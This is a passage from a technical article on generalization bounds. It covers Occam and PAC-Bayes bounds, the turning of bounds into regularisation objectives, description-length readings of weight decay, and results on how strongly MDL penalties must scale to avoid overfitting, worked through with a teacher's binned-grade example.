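| 2% | 10.4% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 20% | 28.4% | 27.2% | 26.6% |

The gain is large at low error rates and minor at 20%, because the number of errors fluctuates much less when errors are rare.

McAllester (2013), in *A PAC-Bayesian Tutorial with A Dropout Bound*, gives a form that keeps most of this gain without a square root or an equation to solve. When q is below p, kl(q‖p) is also at least (p−q)²/(2p), so with probability at least 1 − δ every rule satisfies

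R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( 2R(h)·A(h)/n ).

For any c > 0, the square root is at most R(h)/(2c) + c·A(h)/n. Substituting this and solving for R(h) gives, for every c > 1/2,

R(h) ≤ [ R̂(h) + c·A(h)/n ] / (1 − 1/(2c)).

The user may choose c after seeing the data to make the bound as low as possible. For the 8-bin rule with 2% training error, the best c gives a bound of 6.2% on true risk. The score now enters the bound linearly, as a penalty does in a training objective.

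These refinements can tighten the bound only so far. For any prior with finitely many rules, Langford constructs a learning problem in which each rule copies one input feature and the features err independently at the rate the bound permits. Some rule then reaches or exceeds its binomial bound with probability at least δ − δ², or 4.75% when δ is 5%. Improving on the bound therefore requires further information about the problem, for instance that many of the rules are nearly alike.

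### Randomised predictors

PAC-Bayes bounds can use this kind of information. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a name for guarantees that hold with high probability up to a small error. Instead of one rule, the learner returns a probability distribution Q over rules, and draws a fresh rule from Q for every prediction. Let R(Q) and R̂(Q) be the true risk and training error averaged over Q. In Langford's version, with probability at least 1 − δ, every distribution Q whose training error is below its true risk satisfies

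kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln((n+1)/δ) ) / n.

Here KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) when h is drawn from Q, and it measures how far the learner's distribution Q is from the prior P. If Q puts all its weight on one rule h, then KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/P(h)) = ℓ(h) ln 2, so the penalty is again the description length of h, and the bound differs from the Occam bound only by the extra ln(n+1). Seldin (2025), in *Recursive PAC-Bayes*, calls Occam's razor "the little brother of PAC-Bayes".

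The advantage appears when many rules fit about equally well. Suppose the teacher chooses a rule with 64 bins, but no student in the sample had a homework average below 31%, so the lowest 20 bins are empty. Their labels don't affect the training error, but the code still uses 20 bits to describe them. Let Q keep the other 44 labels and choose each of these 20 by a fair coin toss. Q then spreads its weight evenly over 2^20 rules, each with a prior weight of 2^(−128), so KL(Q‖P) is 108 ln 2 instead of 128 ln 2. With 1,000 examples, the extra ln(n+1) adds back about 10 of the 20 bits removed. In the square-root form of the bound, the margin falls from 0.214 to 0.206. Larger models can have far more bits that the data don't determine.

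PAC-Bayes also works for uncountable hypothesis classes. If P and Q are distributions over real-valued weights, KL(Q‖P) can be finite even though every setting of the weights has probability zero. McAllester's 2013 tutorial takes P to be a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 for each weight, and Q to be the same Gaussian centred on the trained weights. KL(Q‖P) is then half the sum of the squared trained weights, the quantity that weight decay penalises. The guarantee covers the network with random noise added to its weights at each prediction, whereas most people deploy the network without noise.

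### Choosing the language after seeing the data

Every version of the theorem requires the designer to choose the scores before seeing the sample. The learner at the end of the previous section saw the labels first, then gave a one-bit codeword to a rule that had memorised them. Suppose the sample is 1,000 students whose labels are coin tosses. The training error is zero and the realisable bound comes to 0.4%, but the true risk is one half.

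For any one code, the bound fails on at most a fraction δ of samples. But for every sample there is some code for which the bound fails, and this learner searched for such a code. Its code therefore depends on the sample, so the allowance δ × 2^(−ℓ(h)) in the proof is no longer a fixed number and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply.

A fixed code can still use what happens during training. Langford describes a language that names a rule by the choices the learning algorithm made to reach it, such as "second choice, third choice, first choice". The data determine the choices, but the meaning of each codeword is fixed beforehand. A designer who is unsure which code to use can also combine several in advance, as in the previous section.

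A designer who needs to see data before choosing the code can split the sample, for example using 200 of the 1,000 examples to design the code and the other 800 to compute the bound. The 800 are independent of the code, so the proof holds with n = 800. The training error in the bound must count only those 800, although the learner may use all 1,000 to pick a rule. If the designer uses the first 200 to find a code that describes the teacher's 64-bin rule in 20 bits instead of 128, the complexity term falls from 0.214 to 0.103. If the rule still takes 128 bits, the term rises to 0.239.

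Taken to the extreme, the learner uses the first part of the data to settle on one rule and gives that rule a weight of 1. Its score is 0 bits, and the Occam bound turns into the ordinary guarantee for a held-out test set,

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

where n counts only the test examples. With 200 of them the margin is 0.087, about the same as for an 8-bin rule on 1,000 training examples. The price is that the learner has fewer examples to train on, and Langford notes that for some natural algorithms and problems those extra examples would reduce the true error from one half to zero. Seldin's recursive method updates the prior several times in sequence instead of splitting the data just once.

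### Unbounded losses and dependent examples

As described in the first section, a finite sample can miss a rare mistake with a very large loss. For example, a rule fixed in advance might have zero loss on 9,999 examples in 10,000 and a loss of one million on the remaining one, so its true risk is 100. A sample of 1,000 examples misses the high-loss case about 90% of the time, which makes the training loss zero. No margin that depends only on n, δ and the score could cover every such case.

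This matters for language models because their usual training loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next word, has no upper limit. McAllester's 2013 tutorial proposes capping the loss at a value L_max, which multiplies the complexity term by L_max. With a cap of 10, the 8-bin term of 0.084 becomes 0.84. The guarantee then covers only the capped loss. The rule above would have a capped risk of 0.001, which hides the size of any losses above the cap, something a user would want to know.

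The proof uses independence to replace the mean of a product with the product of the means. Suppose the teacher's file of 1,000 records really holds 100 students, each copied ten times. The training error is the same as on the 100 distinct records, so the correct complexity term for 8 bins is 0.265, but putting n = 1,000 into the formula gives 0.084. In *La théorie PAC-Bayes en apprentissage supervisé*, Laviolette traces a similar failure in a PAC-Bayes proof to the step that treats the number of errors as binomial.

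Milder dependence between examples is harder to spot than copies. Langford calls independence the only assumption in this framework that nobody can verify. Langford's example is the weather, where consecutive days are clearly related but well-separated days may be close enough to independent. The words of a text also depend on one another. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* cites versions of these bounds for language models that allow dependent words and unbounded losses, so the independence and bounded-loss conditions can both be relaxed with more work.

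### Where the theorem came from

The realisable bound is the oldest form. In 1984 Leslie Valiant defined learning as a computational task in which an algorithm must return a rule with small error, in reasonable time and with high probability. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed in *Occam's Razor* (1987) that an algorithm learns in this sense if it can always find a nearly shortest rule that agrees with the observations in polynomial time. Such a method became known as an *Occam algorithm*. Kearns and Vazirani's version lets the length of the rule grow with the number of examples, but only more slowly than that number, for example as its square root. Some limit is necessary because a table that stores every example also agrees with the observations but predicts nothing.

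Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, as Keinath-Esmail (2023) recounts in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*. A class that is learnable in Valiant's sense has an Occam algorithm if adding a list of exceptions to a rule never takes the rule out of the class. In their construction the length of the rule depended on δ, a limitation that Keinath-Esmail removed. The 1987 result also needed error-free labels, as Sakakibara stressed in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples*.

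Statisticians reached a similar trade-off from another direction. Barron and Cover (1991), in *Minimum complexity density estimation*, studied how to estimate a probability distribution p by choosing the candidate q that gives the shortest total description of the data. They showed that the speed at which this estimate improves depends on the smallest value, over all candidates, of

L(q)/n + D(p‖q),

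where L(q) is the description length of q and D(p‖q) is its KL divergence from the truth. (The journal first printed the formula with D in the denominator, which Barron and Cover corrected a few months later.) A simple candidate that is slightly wrong can thus beat a complicated one that is exactly right, as long as n is small. McAllester's 2003 paper describes another result of Barron's from the same year that is close to the Occam bound, except that it limits the average risk over samples, and does so in terms of the unknown true risks. A learner could not compute it from the data.

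McAllester's *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998) gives the Occam bound for an arbitrary prior, with training errors allowed. McAllester later described the bound as a simple combination of known inequalities. The larger step in that line of work was the guarantee for randomised predictors. Alquier (2021) credits its first versions to Shawe-Taylor and Williamson in 1997 and to McAllester in 1998. In 1999 McAllester published *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* and a journal version of the 1998 theorems for an arbitrary prior on an arbitrary class, countable or not.

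Suzuki and Wang (2025) find a new use for the countable version in *Overfitting has a limitation*. They start from the fact that computers can only store data from a countable set, and place the prior on the data instead of on the model's parameters. For any learner that ignores the order of its examples, the resulting bound depends on how evenly the data distribution spreads over the possible examples, not on the size of the model. The amount of data the bound requires grows exponentially with a measure of that spread.

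## Turning the bound into a training objective

The Occam bound holds for every rule at once, so a learner can calculate it for each candidate and return the rule with the smallest value. This is *bound minimisation*, and the quantity to minimise is

R̂(h) + √( (ℓ(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

Suppose the teacher has 1,000 records, takes δ = 0.05, and finds the best-fitting rules with 2, 8 and 64 bins:

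| Bins | Training error | Complexity term | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.054 | 0.354 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.084 | 0.204 |
| 64 | 0.08 | 0.214 | 0.294 |

The 8-bin rule has the lowest bound, so the learner returns it. The 64-bin rule could not have had the lowest bound even with no training errors, since its complexity term alone is above 0.204.

This also makes it possible to search the whole infinite class. All rules with k bins have the same score, so the best one has the fewest training errors, which means it predicts the majority outcome in each bin. The teacher can try k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, keeping the lowest bound so far. Once that bound is 0.204, the search can stop at 57 bins, because any rule with 58 or more has a complexity term above 0.204.

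Sutherland gives a more general form of this procedure, *structural risk minimisation* (SRM), which Sterkenburg traces to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's work of 1974. The designer divides a large class into subclasses, such as polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, and gives each subclass a share of δ. The learner finds the best-fitting rule in each subclass, adds a margin that depends on the subclass to the rule's training error, and returns the rule with the lowest total. The subclasses can be uncountable, as long as each has its own guarantee. If every subclass contains a single rule, SRM minimises the Occam bound.

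For neural networks, nobody knows an efficient way to find the best-fitting network of a given size, let alone the one with the lowest bound. Gradient descent may return a network whose bound is well above the minimum. That bound is still valid, but the next guarantee depends on how close it is to the minimum.

### The oracle inequality

Let ĥ be the rule with the lowest bound, let ε(h) be the complexity term, and let h* be any rule fixed without looking at the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ − δ′,

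R(ĥ) ≤ R̂(ĥ) + ε(ĥ)

  ≤ R̂(h*) + ε(h*)

  ≤ R(h*) + ε(h*) + √( ln(1/δ′) / (2n) ).

The first line is the Occam bound. The second holds because ĥ minimises that bound. The third applies Hoeffding's inequality to the single rule h*, and this step fails with probability at most δ′. If the learner gets only within τ of the minimum, the last two lines each need an extra τ.

This is an *oracle inequality*, which compares the learner with someone who knows the true risks and picks h* to minimise the last line. Suppose some 8-bin rule has a true risk of 13%. With δ = δ′ = 0.05, the rule that the teacher's procedure returns has a true risk of at most 13 + 8.4 + 3.9 = 25.3%, with probability at least 90%. The returned rule need not have 8 bins or resemble h*.

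Nowak pointed out that not knowing the right number of bins beforehand increases the complexity term by at most a factor of √2. But the guarantee is much weaker if every good rule has a long description. When the best rule needs 2,000 bits and there are 1,000 examples, ε(h*) is 0.83 and the inequality gives almost no guarantee.

The teacher can calculate the Occam bound but not the bound in the oracle inequality, because R(h*) is unknown. The oracle inequality does show that, for any h* with a finite score, the learner's risk eventually exceeds that of h* by at most an arbitrarily small margin, because both extra terms shrink to zero as n grows. How many examples this takes depends on the score of h*, which is also unknown in advance. Sterkenburg reports that this is the reason given in a standard textbook for doubting whether such a guarantee is a useful definition of learning.

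In the realisable case the learner returns the shortest rule that makes no training errors. The correct rule is itself a candidate, so the learner never returns a longer one. Yang and colleagues conclude that the realisable bound holds with the correct rule's score in place of the returned rule's, so the risk is at most 1.4% if the correct rule has 8 bins. They also show that if a richer language makes every description at most twice as long, this limit rises only to 2.5%.

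### Removing δ from the objective

Because the objective above contains δ, a teacher who wants more confidence can, oddly, end up with a more complicated rule. Suppose the 64-bin rule had made 12 percentage points fewer errors than the 8-bin rule. The 8-bin rule would have the lower bound at δ = 0.05, but the 64-bin rule would have it at δ = 0.000001. This happens because a larger ln(1/δ) under the root makes differences in ℓ(h) matter less.

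Sutherland avoids this with the inequality √(a + b) ≤ √a + √b. Splitting the root gives a slightly looser bound,

R̂(h) + √( ℓ(h) ln 2 / (2n) ) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ),

in which the last term is the same for every rule, so the learner can ignore it and minimise

R̂(h) + √( ℓ(h) ln 2 / (2n) ).

This objective equals 0.337, 0.194 and 0.291 for the three rules, so the learner again returns the 8-bin rule. The proof of the oracle inequality still holds, with √(2 ln(2/δ)/n) as the confidence term. At 95% confidence, the learner's risk then exceeds that of an 8-bin h* by at most 16.0 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the objective that includes δ.

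### From a square root to a linear penalty

Practitioners usually add a multiple of the complexity, not its square root. The two are closely related, because for any a > 0

√a = the minimum over β > 0 of βa + 1/(4β),

and the minimum is at β = 1/(2√a). Write s = ln 2/(2n), so that the square-root objective is R̂(h) + √(s·ℓ(h)). Let ĥ minimise it, and let β be the best value for ĥ, which is 1/(2√(s·ℓ(ĥ))). Then for every rule h,

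R̂(ĥ) + βs·ℓ(ĥ) + 1/(4β) = R̂(ĥ) + √(s·ℓ(ĥ)) ≤ R̂(h) + √(s·ℓ(h)) ≤ R̂(h) + βs·ℓ(h) + 1/(4β).

Cancelling 1/(4β) from both ends shows that ĥ also minimises the linear objective R̂(h) + βs·ℓ(h). So ĥ lies on the *regularisation path*, the set of rules that minimise such an objective for some penalty strength.

It helps to multiply the objective by n, which turns the training error into a count of errors. The factor on ℓ(h) is then the *penalty strength* λ, here the number of training errors that one extra bit has to save. For the square-root objective it works out as

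λ = √( n ln 2 / (8 ℓ(ĥ)) ),

or 2.3 errors per bit for the 8-bin rule. With a linear penalty, the 2-bin rule wins when λ is above 15 errors per bit, the 8-bin rule wins between 0.36 and 15, and the 64-bin rule wins below 0.36. The strength of 2.3 is well inside the middle range.

A rule that is never best under a linear penalty can't be best under the square root either. For instance, a 4-bin rule needs a training error of 0.24 or less to be best at even one λ. Sweeping λ from high to low therefore reaches the minimiser of the square-root objective, and calculating the Occam bound for each rule on the path identifies it. The sweep needs no correction because the bound covers all rules simultaneously. But the matching λ can't be calculated in advance, since it depends on ℓ(ĥ).

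### McAllester's linear bound

It is also possible to start from a bound that is already linear, McAllester's form from the previous section. With P(h) = 2^(−ℓ(h)), it says that with probability at least 1 − δ every rule satisfies

R(h) ≤ (1 / (1 − 1/(2c))) × ( R̂(h) + (c/n)(ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) ), for c > 1/2.

McAllester uses the letter λ for c. Once c is fixed, the factor in front and the ln(1/δ) are the same for every rule, so minimising the bound means minimising

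R̂(h) + (c/n) ln(1/P(h)).

This is ordinary regularisation with λ = c ln 2 errors per bit. McAllester, in *Generalization Theory*, a set of lecture slides, takes c = 5, which makes the factor in front 10/9 and λ about 3.5. The tutorial adds that there is little point in a very large c, since keeping it below 10 raises the bound by a factor of at most 20/19. For the running example:

| Bins | Square-root bound | Linear bound, c = 5 | Linear bound, best c |
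|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.354 | 0.365 | 0.365 |
| 8 | 0.204 | 0.212 | 0.194 |
| 64 | 0.294 | 0.598 | 0.324 |

The last column uses the best c for each rule, which the user may choose after seeing the data. But the PAC-Bayes version, for randomised predictors, requires c to be fixed in advance. McAllester works around this by fixing k candidate values and replacing ln(1/δ) with ln(k/δ).

The two derivations give different penalty strengths. In the first, λ grows with the square root of n for a given rule, and in the second it stays fixed as n increases. The next section discusses which is right.

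### Familiar penalties as description lengths

A penalty on ln(1/P(h)) becomes a familiar regulariser once we choose P. Take a network with d weights and, as in Hinton and van Camp's coding scheme, round each weight to a grid with spacing Δ. Give each grid point w a prior weight proportional to e^(−w²/(2σ²)), a bell curve of width σ. The weights have to sum to one, and on a fine grid the sum of the bell curve's values is close to its area divided by Δ, or σ√(2π)/Δ. Therefore

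ln(1/P(w)) = ‖w‖²/(2σ²) + d·ln( σ√(2π)/Δ ),

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. The first part is the penalty in weight decay, and McAllester's objective multiplies it by c/n. The second part does not depend on the values of the weights.

If the prior is proportional to e^(−|w|/t) instead, which is a Laplace distribution, the result is

ln(1/P(w)) = (|w₁| + … + |w_d|)/t + d·ln(2t/Δ).

The first part is the *L1 penalty*, which tends to set some weights to exactly zero. A uniform prior over b-bit numbers gives a penalty of d·b·ln 2, which only counts parameters and so doesn't affect training within one architecture.

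McAllester also gives a code for *sparse* networks, in which most weights are zero. It records the number of non-zero weights, then the position and value of each. In a network with a million 8-bit weights, a position takes about 20 bits, so each non-zero weight adds about 28 bits and each zero weight adds none. This code is shorter than the plain one when fewer than about 29% of the weights are non-zero.

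A penalty of this kind is useful only to the extent that it matches the length of a real code. In *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) argue that a small weight can contain a lot of information in its decimal places. They encode each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) has a shorter code than the smaller number 0.02234 (1117/50,000). Their tests used six artificial languages, such as strings of correctly matched brackets, for which small networks can give exactly the right probabilities. An evolutionary search started from these ideal networks and could change both the weights and the wiring.

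With the description-length penalty, the loss on test strings stayed within about 2% of the theoretical optimum in all six languages. The L1 penalty led to losses up to 16% above the optimum, and the squared penalty up to 21%. The description-length penalty also shortened some of the hand-built networks by half or more. When the search could change only the weights, the differences between the penalties were much smaller. These languages favour description length, since each has an exact solution with a short description. The method also could not use gradient descent, because the length of a fraction does not change smoothly with its value.

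*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) also interprets earlier penalties as different measures of the description length of a network's weights. It proves that some description-length objectives for transformers have a guarantee like the invariance theorem for Kolmogorov complexity.

### The cost of the grid

The term d·ln(σ√(2π)/Δ) is easy to overlook because it is constant during training, but it can be much larger than the rest of the description. With a million weights, σ = 0.1 and Δ = 0.001, the grid term is about 8 bits per weight, or 8 million bits in total. If the weights are about as large as the prior expects, the squared-norm term adds only 0.7 million bits. With a million training examples, the complexity term is then 1.74, which makes the bound vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. The squared norm alone would give 0.50. Halving the grid spacing adds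 a million bits, even though the network's predictions hardly change.

For a linear penalty with a fixed c and a fixed architecture, the grid term does not change the ranking of networks, so training with weight decay can omit it and still return the same network. The ranking can change in two cases. If the learner compares networks of different sizes, the grid term penalises the number of parameters. If the penalty is under a square root, a large constant reduces the effect of the squared norm. In this example, it makes the matching linear penalty about 3.5 times weaker.

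Adding noise to the weights removes the grid term. If the two Gaussians in the PAC-Bayes bound from the previous section both have width σ, the divergence between them is ‖w‖²/(2σ²), which contains neither Δ nor d. McAllester's slides describe this as "Adding Noise Simulates Limiting Precision". If a network works equally well when each weight moves by about σ, its weights do not have to be specified much more finely than that, so the bound need not include the extra bits.

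The saving depends on how much noise the network tolerates. Suppose its accuracy survives only noise of width σ′, smaller than σ. The divergence is then

‖w‖²/(2σ²) + d·( ln(σ/σ′) + σ′²/(2σ²) − 1/2 ).

If σ′ is a tenth of σ, the second part is 2.6 bits per weight, compared with 8 on the grid. So there is again a term proportional to d, but it depends on the precision the network needs rather than that of the storage format.

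Musat avoids the term in another way when the grid is coarse. Every non-zero weight is at least Δ in size, so there are at most ‖w‖²/Δ² of them. A code that lists only these weights therefore has a length that depends on the norm and not on the size of the network. For the looped networks in Musat's theory, this gives an Occam bound in terms of the norm alone. The approach suits weights restricted to −1, 0 and 1, where the squared norm is the number of non-zero weights. It would be useless for the network above, where ‖w‖²/Δ² is about ten billion.

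### Weight decay from norm shells

Sutherland derives weight decay without using a code for the weights. The setting is a linear classifier with real-valued weights, a smooth loss and inputs of length at most C. The subclasses for SRM are balls of weight vectors with norm up to r, 2r, 4r and so on. A bound on how well each ball can fit random labels gives it a margin proportional to its radius times C/√n. The k-th ball also gets a share of δ proportional to 1/k².

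A weight vector belongs to the smallest ball that contains it, whose radius is at most twice the vector's norm, unless the norm is below r. Naming the ball costs very little, since its number grows only with the logarithm of the norm and the margin depends on the logarithm of that number. So the objective is close to

R̂(w) + (constant/√n)·‖w‖,

where R̂ is now the average smooth loss. Weight decay uses the squared norm, but the identity for √a applies here as well, with a = ‖w‖². Every minimiser of the objective with ‖w‖ also minimises one with ‖w‖² at some strength. Sutherland notes that for this problem the two penalties trace out exactly the same solutions.

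This derivation covers the classifier people would deploy, with no rounding or noise. It also explains why the penalty involves the norm, because a larger ball contains classifiers that can fit more patterns of labels. In the coding derivation, the squared norm comes only from the designer's choice of a Gaussian prior, and a Laplace prior would have been just as valid. However, the norm-shell argument applies only to linear classifiers, while the coding argument applies to any network once the designer has fixed a grid.

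### The two-part code and MAP estimation

Two older methods lead to almost the same objective. The first is the *two-part code*. A sender and a receiver both have the students' homework averages, and the sender wants to transmit the 1,000 outcomes in as few bits as possible. The sender transmits a rule, which takes ℓ(h) bits, and then says which of its predictions are wrong. If the rule makes m mistakes, there are "n choose m" possible sets of mistakes, so the corrections take log₂ of that number. (Stating m takes about 10 more bits for every rule.) The minimum description length principle recommends the rule with the shortest total:

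| Bins | Rule | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 bits | 876 bits | 880 bits |
| 8 | 16 bits | 525 bits | 541 bits |
| 64 | 128 bits | 398 bits | 526 bits |

Here the 64-bin rule does better, because moving from 8 to 64 bins lengthens the rule by 112 bits but removes 40 mistakes, which saves 127 bits of corrections. Each mistake removed saves about 3 bits, so an extra bit of description is justified if it removes about 0.3 mistakes, compared with 2.3 under the square-root bound.

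Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, study a family of methods that minimise λ·ℓ(h) plus the length of the corrections. Setting λ = 1 gives the two-part code, and SRM corresponds roughly to a λ that grows with √n.

The second method is *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimation, which chooses the most probable hypothesis given a prior and the data. By Bayes' theorem this is the rule that minimises

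ln(1/P(h)) + the sum over the examples of ln(1/P(y|x, h)).

In bits, this is again the length of a rule plus the length of the labels given that rule. Zhu and Srebro explain that the two-part code matches MAP estimation under the assumption that some rule in the class generated the labels and noise then flipped a fixed fraction of them.

Dividing by n makes the difference from the Occam objective plain. McAllester's slides show the two side by side for the same logarithmic loss, capped at L_max:

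- Bayes: R̂(h) + (1/n) ln(1/P(h))
- Occam: R̂(h) + (5 L_max/n) ln(1/P(h))

With a cap of 10, the Occam penalty is 50 times stronger. The formulas look alike, but P has a different role in each. In MAP learning, P is a belief about which rule is true, and the result can be wrong if that belief or the noise model is mistaken. In the Occam bound, P only divides the allowed failure probability among the rules. Musat points out a further problem with the Bayesian reading of weight decay. Large networks are usually trained with a *decoupled* version, which shrinks the weights in a separate step, so training no longer follows the gradient of the loss plus a squared penalty.

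Musat connects the ordinary norm penalty to the two-part code. In the looped networks, the function that minimises the summed loss plus λ times the norm penalty has a two-part code length that approaches the shortest possible as tasks grow more complex. The length of the model in this code is its Kolmogorov complexity. The result requires λ to grow with the logarithm of the shortest code length, which nobody can compute, and it requires training to find the global minimum.

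Choosing a grid is also a practical obstacle for two-part codes. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note that the precision of the weights affects the balance between fit and length. They use a code that never transmits the weights. The sender and receiver train the same network on the labels sent so far and use its predictions to encode the next block. The researchers measure complexity by how much longer this code is than the final network's own encoding of all the labels. On two datasets of small images, this measure correlated at more than 0.9 with the gap between training and test performance.

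### Reading the bound as a justification

Prada, Zekri and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Predictive Coding and MDL*, offer a recent example of the argument from bound to objective. Predictive coding is a training method, inspired by theories of the brain, in which each layer of a network reduces its own local prediction errors. They argue that it lowers R̂(θ) + L(θ)/n, where θ is the network's weights and L(θ) = ln(1/P(θ)). They also state a theorem that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every network satisfies

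R(θ) ≤ R̂(θ) + (L(θ) + ln(2/δ))/n,

and call it "a powerful learning-theoretic justification for codelength-based regularization".

The theorem is false as stated. Its proof uses Bernstein's inequality but drops the term for the variance of the loss, so the margin is smaller than the inequality requires. For a counterexample, suppose the labels are coin tosses and one rule has a prior weight of one half. With 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives that rule a margin of 0.0044. But its training error falls more than 0.0044 below its true risk of one half on about 39% of samples, whereas under the theorem this should happen on at most 5%.

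The objective itself has a correct bound behind it. It is McAllester's objective with c = 1, for which the factor in front is 2:

R(θ) ≤ 2 × ( R̂(θ) + (L(θ) + ln(1/δ))/n ).

Minimising their sum therefore minimises a valid bound on true risk, but that bound is nearly twice the value the formula gives. For the teacher's 8-bin rule, the formula gives 0.135 and the corrected bound is 0.268.

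## How strong the penalty should be

On the teacher's 1,000 records, the 64-bin rule had the shortest two-part code, while the 8-bin rule had the lowest Occam bound. The two methods put different prices on a bit of description, and comparing them requires a common unit for the fit. The corrections for a rule with training error q take about n·H(q) bits, where

H(q) = q·log₂(1/q) + (1−q)·log₂(1/(1−q))

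is the *binary entropy* of q. For a rule that errs on 10% of examples, this comes to 0.47 bits per example. In this unit the two-part code has λ = 1 at every sample size. The square-root objective's 2.3 errors per bit for the 8-bin rule come to about 6.7, because at a training error of 12% one more error adds 2.9 bits of corrections. With 100,000 examples λ would be 67 for the same rule. McAllester's constant 3.5 errors per bit, for c = 5, come to about 10.

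A learner is *consistent* if its true risk tends to that of the best rule in the class as n grows. When the best rule makes mistakes, a learner with a fixed λ can fail to be consistent, even though the best rule's description length stays fixed while the evidence for it keeps growing.

### Bad rules that fit by luck

*Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) constructs a learning problem on which the two-part code never leads to the best rule, however much data there is. The label is a fair coin toss. Each input is an infinite list of yes-or-no features, and rule i predicts that the label equals feature i. Feature 0 differs from the label 10% of the time, so rule 0 has a true risk of 10%. All the other rules are bad, with a true risk of, say, 20%, because 40% of the examples are hard. On a hard example each bad rule's feature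 is a separate coin toss, and on an easy example it always matches the label.

Out of 1,000 examples, about 400 are hard. Any given bad rule gets all of them right with probability 2^(−400). But there are infinitely many bad rules, so one of the first 2^400 or so will probably make no mistakes on the sample. This rule can be described by its number, which takes about 417 bits under a prior from Grünwald and Langford (2007), the journal version of the paper. Rule 0 has a very short description, but correcting its 100 or so mistakes takes 464 bits. The learner therefore picks the lucky rule, which has the shorter total, and ends up with twice the error rate of the best rule.

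More data does not help, because both totals grow in proportion to n. A lucky rule with true risk μ′ takes about 2μ′ bits per example, and correcting the errors of the best rule, with true risk μ, takes H(μ) bits per example. The bad rule therefore has the smaller total whenever μ′ is below H(μ)/2. If the best rule errs 10% of the time, the learner can be stuck at any error rate up to 23%. The gap between the two error rates is widest when the best rule errs 20% of the time, where the learner's error can be almost 36%. The learner picks a bad rule with probability at least 1 − 3e^(−2√n), which approaches 1 as n grows.

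Minimising the Occam bound avoids the trap. With δ = 0.05, the lucky rule's 417 bits give it a complexity term of 0.38, which already exceeds rule 0's bound of about 0.15. As n grows, the lucky rule's bound stays near 0.37 and rule 0's falls towards 0.10. The oracle inequality implies that minimising the bound is consistent for every prior that gives each rule a positive weight, as Grünwald and Langford show with δ = 1/n.

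### The exact limit for each penalty strength

Zhu and Srebro work out how bad the damage can be for every λ. Their learning rule, MDL_λ, returns the hypothesis that minimises

λ·ℓ(h) + log₂(n choose n·R̂(h)) ≈ λ·ℓ(h) + n·H(R̂(h))

among those with a training error of at most one half. Without that restriction, a rule that is wrong 90% of the time would look as good as one that is wrong 10% of the time, since their corrections are equally long.

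Suppose some rule with true risk L* has a prior weight of at least 0.1, which is a score of at most 3.3 bits. The *worst-case limit* is the highest true risk at which the learner can remain as n tends to infinity, over all data distributions and all priors that satisfy the Kraft condition. For λ up to 1 it is

1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ).

For λ above 1, Zhu and Srebro's formula simplifies to an equation for the limit q, which lies between L* and one half:

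(λ−1)·log₂( 1 / (q^a + (1−q)^a) ) = H(L*), where a = λ/(λ−1).

Two values of L* show how the limit changes with λ:

| λ | Limit when the best rule errs on 10% | Limit when the best rule errs on 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 11% |
| 1 | 28% | 5.4% |
| 2 | 17% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 12% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 11% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 10.1% | 1.0% |

The lower-bound half of the proof simplifies Grünwald and Langford's construction. Each bad rule errs on every example independently with probability L′, with no distinction between hard and easy examples. A bad rule gets all n right with probability (1−L′)ⁿ, so the number of a rule that does so takes about n·log₂(1/(1−L′)) bits. At an error rate of 20%, this is 322 bits for 1,000 examples, compared with 400 in the original construction. Because a perfect fit takes fewer bits, worse rules can be selected, and for λ = 1 and L* = 10% the limit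 rises from 23% to 28%. For larger λ, the penalty on a perfect fit is too large, and the selected rule is a bad one whose training error is below its true risk but above zero. At λ = 2, for example, its training error is about 4% and its true risk is almost 17%.

The upper half, which covers every prior, starts from the KL form of the Occam bound. Let p be the learner's training error and q its true risk, and measure the KL divergence in bits. The bound limits kl(p‖q) to about ℓ(h)/n. Multiply both sides by λ and add H(p). The right-hand side is now the learner's own objective divided by n, and since the learner minimised that objective, it is no larger than the value for the best rule, which tends to H(L*). In the limit, therefore,

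λ·kl(p‖q) + H(p) ≤ H(L*).

The largest q that satisfies this for some p is the worst-case limit. Grünwald and Langford had no upper limit for the two-part code.

Researchers call overfitting *benign* if the learner still reaches the best risk in the limit, *tempered* if it ends up worse than that but better than guessing, and *catastrophic* if it may do no better than guessing. In the worst case, every fixed λ of 1 or more leads to tempered overfitting. For λ below 1, overfitting is tempered only if H(L*) is less than λ. At λ = 0.5, this requires the best rule's error rate to be below 11%. If λ shrinks to zero as n grows, the worst-case error rate approaches 100%, even if a very simple rule has an error rate of only 1%.

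A tempered learner can still do much worse than the best rule. At λ = 1, its error rate can be more than five times the best rule's when the best rule has a 1% error rate, and almost eight times when the best rule has a 0.1% error rate. No constant multiple of L* bounds the learner's error in every case, because H(L*) falls towards zero much more slowly than L* does.

### How fast the penalty should grow

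If λ tends to infinity more slowly than n/log n, MDL_λ is consistent for every prior. Zhu and Srebro also prove a guarantee for finite samples. For every rule h* and every λ above 1, the expected true risk of the returned rule is at most

R(h*) + C/(1 − 2R(h*)) × [ 1/λ + λ·(ℓ(h*) + log n)/n + √(log³n / n) ],

where the constant C is the same for all priors and distributions. The term 1/λ limits the damage from lucky rules, and the next term is the cost of penalising h* itself. They balance at

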